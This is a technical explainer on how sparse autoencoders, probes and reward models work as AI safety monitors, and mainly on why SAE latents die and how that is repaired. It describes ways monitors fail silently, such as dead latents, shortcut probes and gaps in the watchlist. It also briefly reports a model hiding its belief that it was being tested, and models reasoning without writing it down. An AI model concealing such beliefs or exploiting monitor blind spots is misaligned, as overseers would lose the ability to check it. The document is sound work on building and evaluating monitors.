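# Dead, dense and duplicated units in learned monitoring tools

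## Monitoring tools that are themselves trained

A learned monitor is a trained model whose output people use to watch or judge another model, usually a large language model. The language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations carry information about the text that may never appear in the model's reply. Three kinds of learned monitor recur in safety work. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into thousands of units that people can try to label, a probe scores activations for one property, and a reward model scores finished text. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the purpose of monitoring in general as detecting concerning behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review.

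Some monitoring can be done without training a new tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a language model's own neurons as detectors, with no extra training and no labelled examples. The neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Training therefore improves accuracy, but it also adds a source of error, because a trained tool learns whatever lowers its training loss, which is never quite the same as raising an alarm when it should.

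### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to a mix of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and a readout along one feature's direction also picks up the features that overlap with it.

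Sparsity makes this workable. Two features can share a single dimension, one stored as positive values and the other as negative values. If both are rare, they hardly ever occur together, so keeping only the positive part recovers the first feature nearly perfectly, and doing the same after flipping the sign recovers the other. A purely linear readout, however, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

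An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. Its input is one activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, and it learns from a large pile of such vectors with no labels attached. Its output is a list of values for its latents, most of them zero, together with a reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the steps are

$$\boldsymbol{\pi} = W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \mathbf{f} = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\pi}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

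The encoder gives each latent $i$ a pre-activation $\pi_i$. The firing rule $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero and passes on the rest as $f_i$. The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that fired, each multiplied by its $f_i$. Those directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they form the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}),$$

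the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on using many latents, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between the two. The dictionary is usually far larger than the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents, and trained on 8 billion activation vectors.

Nothing in this loss refers to meaning. People supply the labels afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a latent fires most strongly.

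Three firing rules are common, and the choice among them matters a good deal for what goes wrong later. The oldest is the ReLU, $f_i = \max(0, \pi_i)$, with an L1 penalty, $S = \sum_i |f_i|$. L1 gives training a smooth gradient, but it penalizes the size of each value as well as its presence, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present. An SAE can also reduce the penalty without changing anything else, by shrinking all its latent values and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every direction to length one.

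TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each input and zeroes the others. This fixes the number of active latents directly, so no sparsity penalty is needed. Whether a latent fires depends on how its pre-activation compares with those of the other latents on the same input.

JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold $\theta_i$ and outputs the pre-activation unchanged if it is above the threshold, and zero otherwise. The penalty is the number of active latents, known as L0. This number changes in jumps, so its slope with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient descent cannot minimize it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use an estimated slope that is nonzero only when a pre-activation falls within a narrow window around the threshold.

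### Probes and reward models

A probe is a much smaller object, often just one weight per activation coordinate. Its training data are texts with yes-or-no labels, for instance "asks for help with a cyberattack" or "does not". Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the simplest version, a linear probe averaged over the $n$ tokens of a text, as

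$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j + b,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$, from a layer in the middle of the model. A logistic function squeezes $s$ into a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to bring that number close to the label. The attraction is cost. The language model has computed its activations anyway, so the probe adds little more than a multiplication. In 2025 Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, at almost no extra computation.

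A reward model takes a text prompt and response and returns one number. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a record of which one a person or another model preferred, and the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Developers mostly use the scores to train language models, but the scores can also be used to judge outputs after the fact. Adding ten to every score leaves every comparison unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. While a probe's 0.9 can be read at least loosely as a probability on data like its training set, a reward of 0.9 can't be interpreted without knowing what other responses score.

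### Four latents worked by hand

Suppose a model's activations have just two coordinates, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, x_2)$. The first is large on tokens from requests for malware. The second lies between 1 and 3 on every token, whatever the text is about. A ReLU SAE with four latents and no decoder bias might look like this:

| Latent | Pre-activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.5x_1 - 0.5$ | $(1, 0)$ |
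| B | $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 10$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
| C | $x_2$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| D | $0.5x_1 - 0.5$ | $(1, 0)$ |

For the token $(7, 2)$, the pre-activations are 3, −4.2, 2 and 3, and the ReLU turns them into 3, 0, 2 and 3. The decoder returns $3(1,0) + 2(0,1) + 3(1,0) = (6, 2)$. The squared error is 1 and the L1 sum is 8.

The first coordinate is 1 too low because the bias of −0.5, which keeps A and D quiet on weak values of $x_1$, also subtracts from strong ones. JumpReLU avoids this by replacing the bias with a threshold of 0.5. A and D then fire on exactly the same tokens as before but output 3.5 each, which restores $(7, 2)$. TopK with $k = 2$, applied to the original pre-activations, keeps A and D and discards C. The reconstruction falls to $(6, 0)$ and the squared error rises to 5, because the copy takes C's place. Under ReLU and L1, replacing A and D with one latent of double strength would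 give the same reconstruction and the same L1 sum, so merging them would not lower the loss.

Suppose we run the SAE over 100 tokens. Four come from malware requests and have $x_1$ values of 7, 5, 3 and 0.8. The other 96 are harmless. One of these, from a question about antivirus software, has $x_1 = 2$, ten have $x_1 = 0.9$, and the remaining 85 have $x_1 < 0.5$.

The firing rate is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. Latent A fires whenever $x_1$ exceeds 1, which happens on three malware tokens and the antivirus question, so its firing rate is 4%. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector flags, here three out of four. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here one out of 96.

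AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative, counting a tie as half. It measures ranking, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Here, 4 malware tokens and 96 harmless tokens form 384 pairs. The three malware tokens on which A fires score above every harmless token, which contributes 3 × 96 = 288. The fourth scores zero, so it falls below the token from the antivirus question and ties with the other 95 harmless tokens, which contributes 95 / 2 = 47.5. The AUROC is therefore 335.5 / 384, or 0.87.

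A linear probe that reads $x_1$ directly does better on this measure because it has no firing rule that turns small values into ties. It ranks the fourth malware token, at 0.8, above 85 harmless tokens and below 11, so the AUROC is 373/384, or 0.97.

| Monitor | Tokens flagged | Recall | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A (normal) | 4% | 75% | 1% | 0.87 |
| Latent B (never fires) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
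| Latent C (always fires) | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 0.50 |
| Latent D (copy of A) | 4% | 75% | 1% | 0.87 |
| Probe, threshold 1 | 4% | 75% | 1% | 0.97 |
| Probe, threshold 0.7 | 15% | 100% | 11% | 0.97 |

(The figure for C assumes that $x_2$ is spread the same way on malware and harmless tokens.)

A probe with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.97 still misses a quarter of the cases at a threshold of 1. Accuracy is even more misleading. Latent B is right on about 96 of 100 tokens just by not firing, while latent A is right on 98. When the target is rare, a monitor that never fires gets a very high accuracy score, and dangerous requests make up much less than 4% of real traffic.

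A hundred tokens are far too few to call B dead. A latent for a rare concept may not activate for a long time, so researchers call a latent dead only if it stays inactive over a stated window, such as 10 million tokens.

### From a score to an alarm

To use an SAE as a monitor, someone reads through the latents' labels, makes a watchlist of those that seem to stand for something worrying, and sets a threshold for each. The alarm goes off when any of them exceeds its threshold. Bricken and colleagues listed watching for the activation of a specific feature among the uses of a good decomposition. Such a monitor covers only what is on the list. A latent that never fired while people were writing labels has no example texts, so nobody can say what it stands for, and it probably won't be listed. The monitor is therefore more likely to miss a concept because the concept has no entry than because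 a listed latent is dead.

For a probe, the developer chooses a threshold above which to flag an example, usually on a separate set of examples, and accepts some mixture of missed cases and false alarms. For a reward model, low scores are the bad ones, so the developer can hold back or review any response that scores below a threshold. The scale has no meaningful zero, so the developer has to set this threshold from the scores of responses already known to be good or bad, and may have to reset it after retraining the reward model.

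Monitors that need little compute often serve as the first stage of a chain and pass flagged exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier. This makes false alarms at the first stage fairly harmless, but it doesn't help with missed cases, because the second classifier never receives them. If the probe in the example is the first stage and its threshold is 1, the whole chain's recall cannot exceed 75%.

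### Faulty units and faulty outputs

Some faults are confined to individual units and can occur in an otherwise sound dictionary. Unit B is dead, and unit C is dense, a term researchers often reserve for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Units A and D are duplicates because their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, which means the directions are parallel.

A probe has only one output, so if that output is faulty, the whole probe is. If every malware request in the training set contained code and no harmless request did, the probe could lower its loss by detecting code. A probe that learned this shortcut would score every request by whether it contained code. Reward models can also fail completely when their scores collapse, meaning that good and bad responses get nearly the same score, and changing the threshold can't recover the lost difference.

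The literature tends to treat these problems separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, covers dead, duplicated and absorbed features in its chapter on extracting features and the critiques of probing two chapters later. This separation has some merit, since the causes differ and a repair for dead latents will not fix a shortcut. But anyone who relies on the monitoring tool has the same problem in both cases, because training met its own target and the metric that developers usually report does not reveal the fault. Deleting latent B leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, and the code-detecting probe will have a very high AUROC on test data with the same quirk. Shi and colleagues report a similar result, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully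 trained ones on several common evaluations.

### What is in use in late 2026

Published accounts of deployed monitors mostly describe probes. Kramár and colleagues report that Google runs them in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic screens all traffic with a linear probe, which passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of probe and classifier for a final judgment. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) names activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. SAEs seem to be used mainly in research. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them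 a valuable tool and presented a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

A newer family of tools translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of latents, but the training target is again reconstruction, which does not directly require a description to be true.

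Demand for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason for the Anthropic interpretability team's turn toward present-day safety work, and says it makes improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly more urgent.

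## Why latents stop firing

A latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires. During training, an optimizer works out the gradient for every weight, meaning how a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. Write $\mathbf{w}_i$ for the encoder weights of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ for its decoder direction. For an SAE with the ReLU rule and an L1 penalty, one token $\mathbf{x}$ contributes the gradients

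$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = \big(\lambda - 2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\big)\,\sigma'(\pi_i)\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i} = -2 f_i\,(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

The factor $\sigma'(\pi_i)$ is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones. When the latent does not fire on a token, the slope and the output $f_i$ are both zero, so both gradients are exactly zero.

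Latent B in the worked example had the pre-activation $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 10$. Raising its bias from −10 to −5 would make it fire on the malware token $(7, 2)$ and cut the squared error there from 1 to 0.68. But no token produces a gradient that pushes the bias up. TopK causes the same problem for latents whose pre-activations are positive but never among the $k$ largest.

A silent latent can revive only if something other than its own weights changes. Many SAEs subtract a shared bias $\mathbf{b}$ from the activations before encoding them, and training the live latents keeps changing this bias, which can make a silent latent fire again. Under TopK, a silent latent can also rise in the ranking when other latents' values shrink. The design that Anthropic published in April 2024 uses ReLU and subtracts nothing from the input, so a latent that is negative on every token cannot revive.

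### What counts as dead

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many tokens it is checked on. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. Over 10 million tokens, a latent that fires on average once per million will almost certainly fire at least once. One that fires once per ten million has a 37% chance of never firing, and one that fires once per billion has a 99% chance.

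In work on language models, a latent usually counts as dead if it has not fired in ten million tokens. Anthropic used this window in April 2024 for SAEs on small transformers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used it a month later for three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used it for TopK SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4.

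| SAE trained on | Latents | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers | 131,072 | under 1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% |
| GPT-2 small, no countermeasures | 2 million | up to 90% |
| GPT-4, with countermeasures | 16 million | 7% |

Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary were alive by this count, though some of the others may have been working latents for very rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency is above a threshold slightly below one over the number of live latents. Here, that threshold is roughly once per 12 million tokens. A latent that fired at that rate would have about a 43% chance of not firing during the window. A longer window would separate such latents from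 dead ones.

A latent can also fire now and then and still be useless. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features so that they could check every latent against the truth. When they allowed only about 15 active latents per sample, they found many dead latents in two relatives of TopK: BatchTopK, which picks the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. These latents did still fire, but much more rarely than once per counting window. Rare concepts can't explain this, since even the rarest feature in the data should turn up about once in 2,000 samples. The researchers suspect that training had settled into a poor local minimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves.

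### Under 1% in April, 65% in May

Anthropic's first and its worst Claude-era figures for dead latents are a month apart and use the same definition of a dead latent. The training method is also broadly the same, as Templeton and colleagues refer to the April write-up for its details. But by the second figure, the dictionaries were much wider and the model under study was much larger.

The April results come from transformers with one or four layers. Anthropic reported reaching "single digit millions" of latents without issues, apparently because the loss kept falling as the dictionary grew. It also warned that its method of setting initial weights made the starting reconstruction worse at larger widths, which might eventually cause problems. On Claude 3 Sonnet, only 2% of latents were dead at 1 million latents. That share rose sharply somewhere between 1 million and 4 million, close to the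 range that had looked safe on small models.

A shortage of data per latent probably contributed. Templeton and colleagues chose the length of the 34-million-latent run to minimize loss for a fixed amount of computation. They found that as the compute budget grows, the best number of latents grows somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, so larger runs planned this way have less data per latent. They also reason that if a concept must appear a fixed number of times before a latent can learn it, the data should grow in proportion to the dictionary. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly by training the same wide dictionary for much longer, so it is unknown how many of the 22 million silent latents would fire if trained on more data.

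### Sparsity pressure and the ultralow density cluster

An early clue to the causes came from latents that were nearly dead. Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that some latents stop firing during training. In their widest dictionaries, most latents ended up in what they called the "ultralow density cluster", a separate hump at the low end of the histogram of firing rates. These latents fired very rarely, and their firing had no pattern that anyone could easily identify.

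Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work, and Anthropic described his results in a February 2024 update. He found that the encoder weights of the latents in the cluster all pointed in nearly the same direction, and that this direction recurred in an SAE trained from a different random seed. The latents' decoder directions looked random. Nanda could not match the shared encoder direction to any kind of text, although its recurrence across seeds suggests that it reflects something real in the language model.

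Anthropic's explanation starts from latents that never learned a useful decoder direction. In the gradient formula above, the bracket $\lambda - 2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$ favours stronger firing only when the remaining error has a component of more than $\lambda/2$ along $\mathbf{d}_i$. In the 512-dimensional space that Bricken and colleagues studied, the error's component along a random direction is typically about 4% of the error's length, and it has the wrong sign half the time. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes the activation down every time the latent fires. If the encoder and decoder start out unrelated, each firing therefore weakens the latent slightly on average, until it hardly fires at all. The decline also slows down, because a latent that fires less often gets fewer updates. This may be why so many latents had very low firing rates instead of zero.

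The shared direction was a side effect of how the SAE subtracts its bias. A few of the language model's neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset, and after the subtraction each of them gives the encoder a nearly constant, nonzero input. A weight of the opposite sign on a constant input has the same effect as a lower bias. So every gradient that pushes a latent to fire less also strengthens its weights on these neurons, while its weights on all other neurons shrink towards zero. The direction came from the language model's activations but carried no meaning. Anthropic concluded that the cluster was a case of the L1 penalty killing latents before they find a useful direction, which it called a constant struggle in training SAEs.

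Later experiments support the claim that the L1 penalty contributes to latent death. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ReLU SAEs on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, with no dead latents at the start. Under the strongest of four L1 penalties, about 80% died. Raising the penalty gradually seems to help. In April 2024 Anthropic started it at zero and increased it over the first 5% of training, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no trouble with dead latents in their L1 SAEs as long as they increased the penalty gradually over the first third. A small dictionary does not by itself prevent dead latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead latents in standard ReLU SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on small language models.

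The L1 penalty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rarely firing latents in *SynthSAEBench* appeared in SAEs without one. Gao and colleagues found no separate low-density cluster in their TopK SAEs, which also have no L1 penalty. That result fits Anthropic's account, but Gao and colleagues also trained with the AuxK loss, which gives a training signal to any latent that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens and so might have removed the cluster anyway.

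### Lost competitions and oversized steps

Under TopK, a latent can also die because others outrank it. With $k = 2$, A and D outranked latent C on $(7, 2)$. If they did so on every token, C would be dead, like B.

The wider the dictionary, the less often an average latent can fire. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, it fires on 0.8% of tokens. With $k = 32$ and 2 million latents, the setting in which Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die without countermeasures, it fires on about 0.0016%, some 500 times less often. That is still about 160 firings per 10 million tokens, so the counting window is long enough for a typical latent to fire. But each latent gets very few updates, and a small group that fires often leaves even fewer for the rest.

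Too high a learning rate can also kill latents, because a single update can push a latent below zero on every token, leaving it no gradient to bring it back. The evidence on how often this happens is somewhat inconsistent. Simon and colleagues write that changing the learning rate alone moved the death rate from near zero to over 90% on artificial data, with or without a correction to the activations. But according to the caption of the plot they refer to, the death rate in the corrected SAEs stayed below 6% at every learning rate tested. Gao and colleagues noticed anecdotally that the number of dead latents fell when they lowered the learning rate late in training.

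Adam, the optimizer that most SAE work uses, can cause a related problem. It divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. During a long silence this average decays almost to zero, so the first gradient afterwards is very large by comparison. With the usual settings (0.9 and 0.999), one firing after a long silence moves each affected weight by about three times the learning rate immediately, and by about thirty times the learning rate in total as momentum continues the movement over later steps. Simon and colleagues cite earlier work in which such an update immediately returned a briefly revived unit to permanent silence.

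### Dead before the first training step

The same SAE, with the same settings, ends up with almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. None of the causes above explains this difference. Simon and colleagues traced it to the activations. Where many latents die, a few coordinates hold large values that barely change from one input to the next. Most of the latents in these cases were dead before training began, though the researchers had expected the large values to disrupt training itself.

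In the worked example, $x_2$ is never below 1, so a latent that read $-x_2$ would never fire. The problem is worse when one coordinate sits near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A weight of only −0.01 on the large coordinate then shifts a latent's pre-activation by about −10, far more than the other coordinates can offset.

To see how many latents this kills, let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average activation vector and split the pre-activation into two parts:

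$$\pi_i = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on content. At the start of training the biases are zero and each $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a random vector of length one. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the projection of such a vector onto any fixed vector follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the fixed vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Shifts therefore vary across latents with a standard deviation of $\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Signals vary across tokens with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. The ratio of the two is the outlier severity,

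$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert},$$

and the number of dimensions cancels out.

A latent with a negative shift survives if at least one token has a signal large enough to lift it above zero. Among $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is 4.26. The latent is dead if its shift is more negative than that, and the share of latents with such a shift is

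$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

TopK sets a higher bar than zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts almost completely decide the ranking, so the same $k$ latents win on nearly every token. A latent then has to reach the level that only a share $k/n$ of all $n$ shifts exceed, which lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. The same reasoning gives

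$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 15$, $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k = 2.42$ and $C/\gamma = 0.284$. The first formula gives $\Phi(-0.284)$, or about 39%, and the second gives $\Phi(2.136)$, or about 98%. The 98% includes the 39%, because a latent that never exceeds zero never exceeds the higher threshold either. The other 59% have positive pre-activations on at least some tokens but never rank in the top 64. Only about 130 of the 8,192 latents can fire.

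| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The ReLU column levels off at one half because a random direction is as likely to point along the mean as against it. (The latents that point strongly along it fire on everything, which is a fault of its own.)

Unlike the deaths of rare latents, these deaths barely depend on the counting window, because a latent whose shift is many times larger than any signal it will ever receive stays silent however long the window is. At $\gamma = 15$, extending the window from 10,000 tokens to a million lowers the share of dead ReLU latents only from 40% to 38%.

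### How well γ predicts deaths

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations in which they could set $\gamma$ themselves. Deaths always rose with $\gamma$, and the ReLU curve closely matched the prediction. The result was the same whether they raised $\gamma$ by increasing the mean or reducing the variation, so the ratio seems to be what matters.

They then measured 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put all cases in the same order, was 0.82 between $\gamma$ and deaths by ReLU and 0.89 between $\gamma$ and deaths by TopK. These correlations are strong for formulas that were not fitted to the data. The predicted levels also look about right. AlphaFold3 and an early layer of the protein model ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both start with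 about 98% of latents dead.

Tokens can differ greatly in the overall size of their activations, which inflates $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ without affecting which latents fire. Simon and colleagues therefore rescale every token before they compute $\gamma$. Without that step, the correlation within one image model, DINOv3-7B, is −0.61, the opposite sign to the one expected. The ReLU formula also predicts too many dead latents where signals have heavy tails. In some layers of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 tokens is around 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, and these rare extremes activate latents that the formula predicts are dead.

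Dead latents may matter less for monitoring language models than the headline rates suggest. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model in their suite. The cases in which most latents stayed dead come from models of proteins, genomes and images. Before training, 68% of latents were dead in the worst layer of ModernBERT, 33% in that of GPT-2 and 10% in that of Pythia-410M, but the offsets in language models are mild enough for training to overcome.

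The language models in the suite are small by current standards and account for only 87 of the 454 combinations. The dictionaries are also small, with 8,192 latents. On GPT-2 small, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents, while Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% died in a dictionary of 2 million. Gao and colleagues had also initialized the shared bias to a robust average of the activations, which should have removed most of the shift. A large mean is therefore a poor explanation for the deaths in very wide language-model dictionaries. Competition among millions of latents to be among the few that fire, with few updates for each, looks more likely.

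### Slow revival through the bias

Latents that are dead at the start of training can recover, but the two kinds of death recover at very different speeds. Simon and colleagues studied this on artificial data with $\gamma = 20$. At first, the same few latents have the top k activations on every input, and those activations go toward reproducing the mean. Once these latents have learned the mean, their activations shrink, which lowers the threshold for the top k and lets other latents fire. Nearly all the latents killed by TopK recovered within about 200,000 training steps, even when the researchers froze the shared bias.

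Latents stuck below zero begin to respond to content only as the bias $\mathbf{b}$ approaches the mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, because subtracting $\mathbf{b}$ from the input then cancels the shift. None revived when the bias was frozen. When it was trained, how long revival took depended heavily on $\gamma$. At $\gamma \le 5$, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% at $\gamma = 20$ but only 50–70% at $\gamma \ge 30$, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

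The bias learns the mean slowly because the live latents learn it first. The gradient on an encoder weight is proportional to the input, so a large mean produces large weight updates, but it doesn't scale the gradient on the bias in the same way. Once the live latents reproduce the mean, little error remains to move the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the latents and trained only the bias, it covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

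The shrinking that revives some latents by letting them into the top $k$ also pushes others below zero. At $\gamma = 20$, about one latent newly died by ReLU for every two that escaped death by TopK, and from $\gamma = 30$ upwards the ratio was roughly one to one. In a layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, deaths by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while deaths by ReLU rose by 76. The total barely changed, so someone who tracked only that might have concluded that nothing was happening. The AuxK loss can prevent some of these new deaths at moderate $\gamma$, but it does not speed up the bias.

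$\gamma$ predicts how many latents start out dead, and the absolute size of the mean strongly affects how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and the ESM3 layer with the same $\gamma$ both began with about 98% of their latents dead, but the mean activation vector has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, the dead share had fallen to 83% in ESM3 and was still 98% in AlphaFold3.

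### Activations that vary in too few directions

Starting with the mean already subtracted, known as mean-centring, removes the shift and nearly all of these deaths. Among the middle layers that Simon and colleagues trained on, it failed on one model, Evo1, which models DNA sequences. There, mean-centring cut the share of latents dead at the start from 96% to 73%, and training lowered it only to about 58%.

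Evo1's activations have 4,096 coordinates, but 99% of their variance lies along 4 directions. A random latent's pre-activation varies a lot if the latent lines up with one of those four directions and very little otherwise, so the well-aligned latents repeatedly take the top $k$ places. Even a latent with moderate variance can miss the top $k$ every time if its pre-activation rises and falls with that of a stronger latent, because both peak on the same tokens. To check that this concentration of variance was the cause, Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance across directions. The number of dead latents fell steadily and reached zero well before the variance was equal.

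The earliest layers of four other models, all of proteins or images, showed a weaker form of this, with 20–26% of latents dead at the start even after centring. The language models tested had no such deaths in any layer.

This concentration, called low rank, still matters in at least one part of language models, the output of attention, which moves information between tokens in each layer. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that this output effectively uses only about 60% of its dimensions, compared with about 90% for the model's other main activations. In SAEs with 1 million latents trained on attention outputs, 87% of latents were dead, and changing the approach to account for the low rank brought that below 1%. The concentration is mild compared with Evo1's. Simon and colleagues measured an even lower effective rank in GPT-2's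 most affected layer, about 46% of its dimensions, yet centring left no dead latents there at the start. The two groups may not measure rank in quite the same way, but the obvious difference is again dictionary size, with 8,192 latents in the GPT-2 case against a million for the attention outputs. Unevenness that causes little trouble in a small dictionary may be enough to leave most latents dead in a large one.

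## Resampling, auxiliary losses and better starting points

No gradient reaches a silent latent, so ordinary training cannot repair it. A repair can instead overwrite the latent's weights or add a loss that still depends on them. Initializing the weights differently can also prevent many latents from going silent, usually with very little extra compute.

### Resampling

Resampling gives up on whatever a dead latent was and reuses its slot for an input that the SAE handles badly. Bricken and colleagues did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run:

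1. Find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss $L(\mathbf{x})$ on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one input with probability $P(\mathbf{x}_j) = L(\mathbf{x}_j)^2 / \sum_k L(\mathbf{x}_k)^2$.
4. Set the latent's decoder direction to $\mathbf{x}_j / \lVert\mathbf{x}_j\rVert$.
5. Point its encoder weights the same way, make them 0.2 times as long as the average live latent's, and set its encoder bias to zero.
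6. Clear the optimizer's running averages for every weight that changed.

The chance of selecting an input is proportional to its squared loss, so an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be selected. The short encoder weights and zero bias make the new latent fire weakly, and mainly on inputs like the one it copies, so it doesn't disturb the rest of the SAE much at first.

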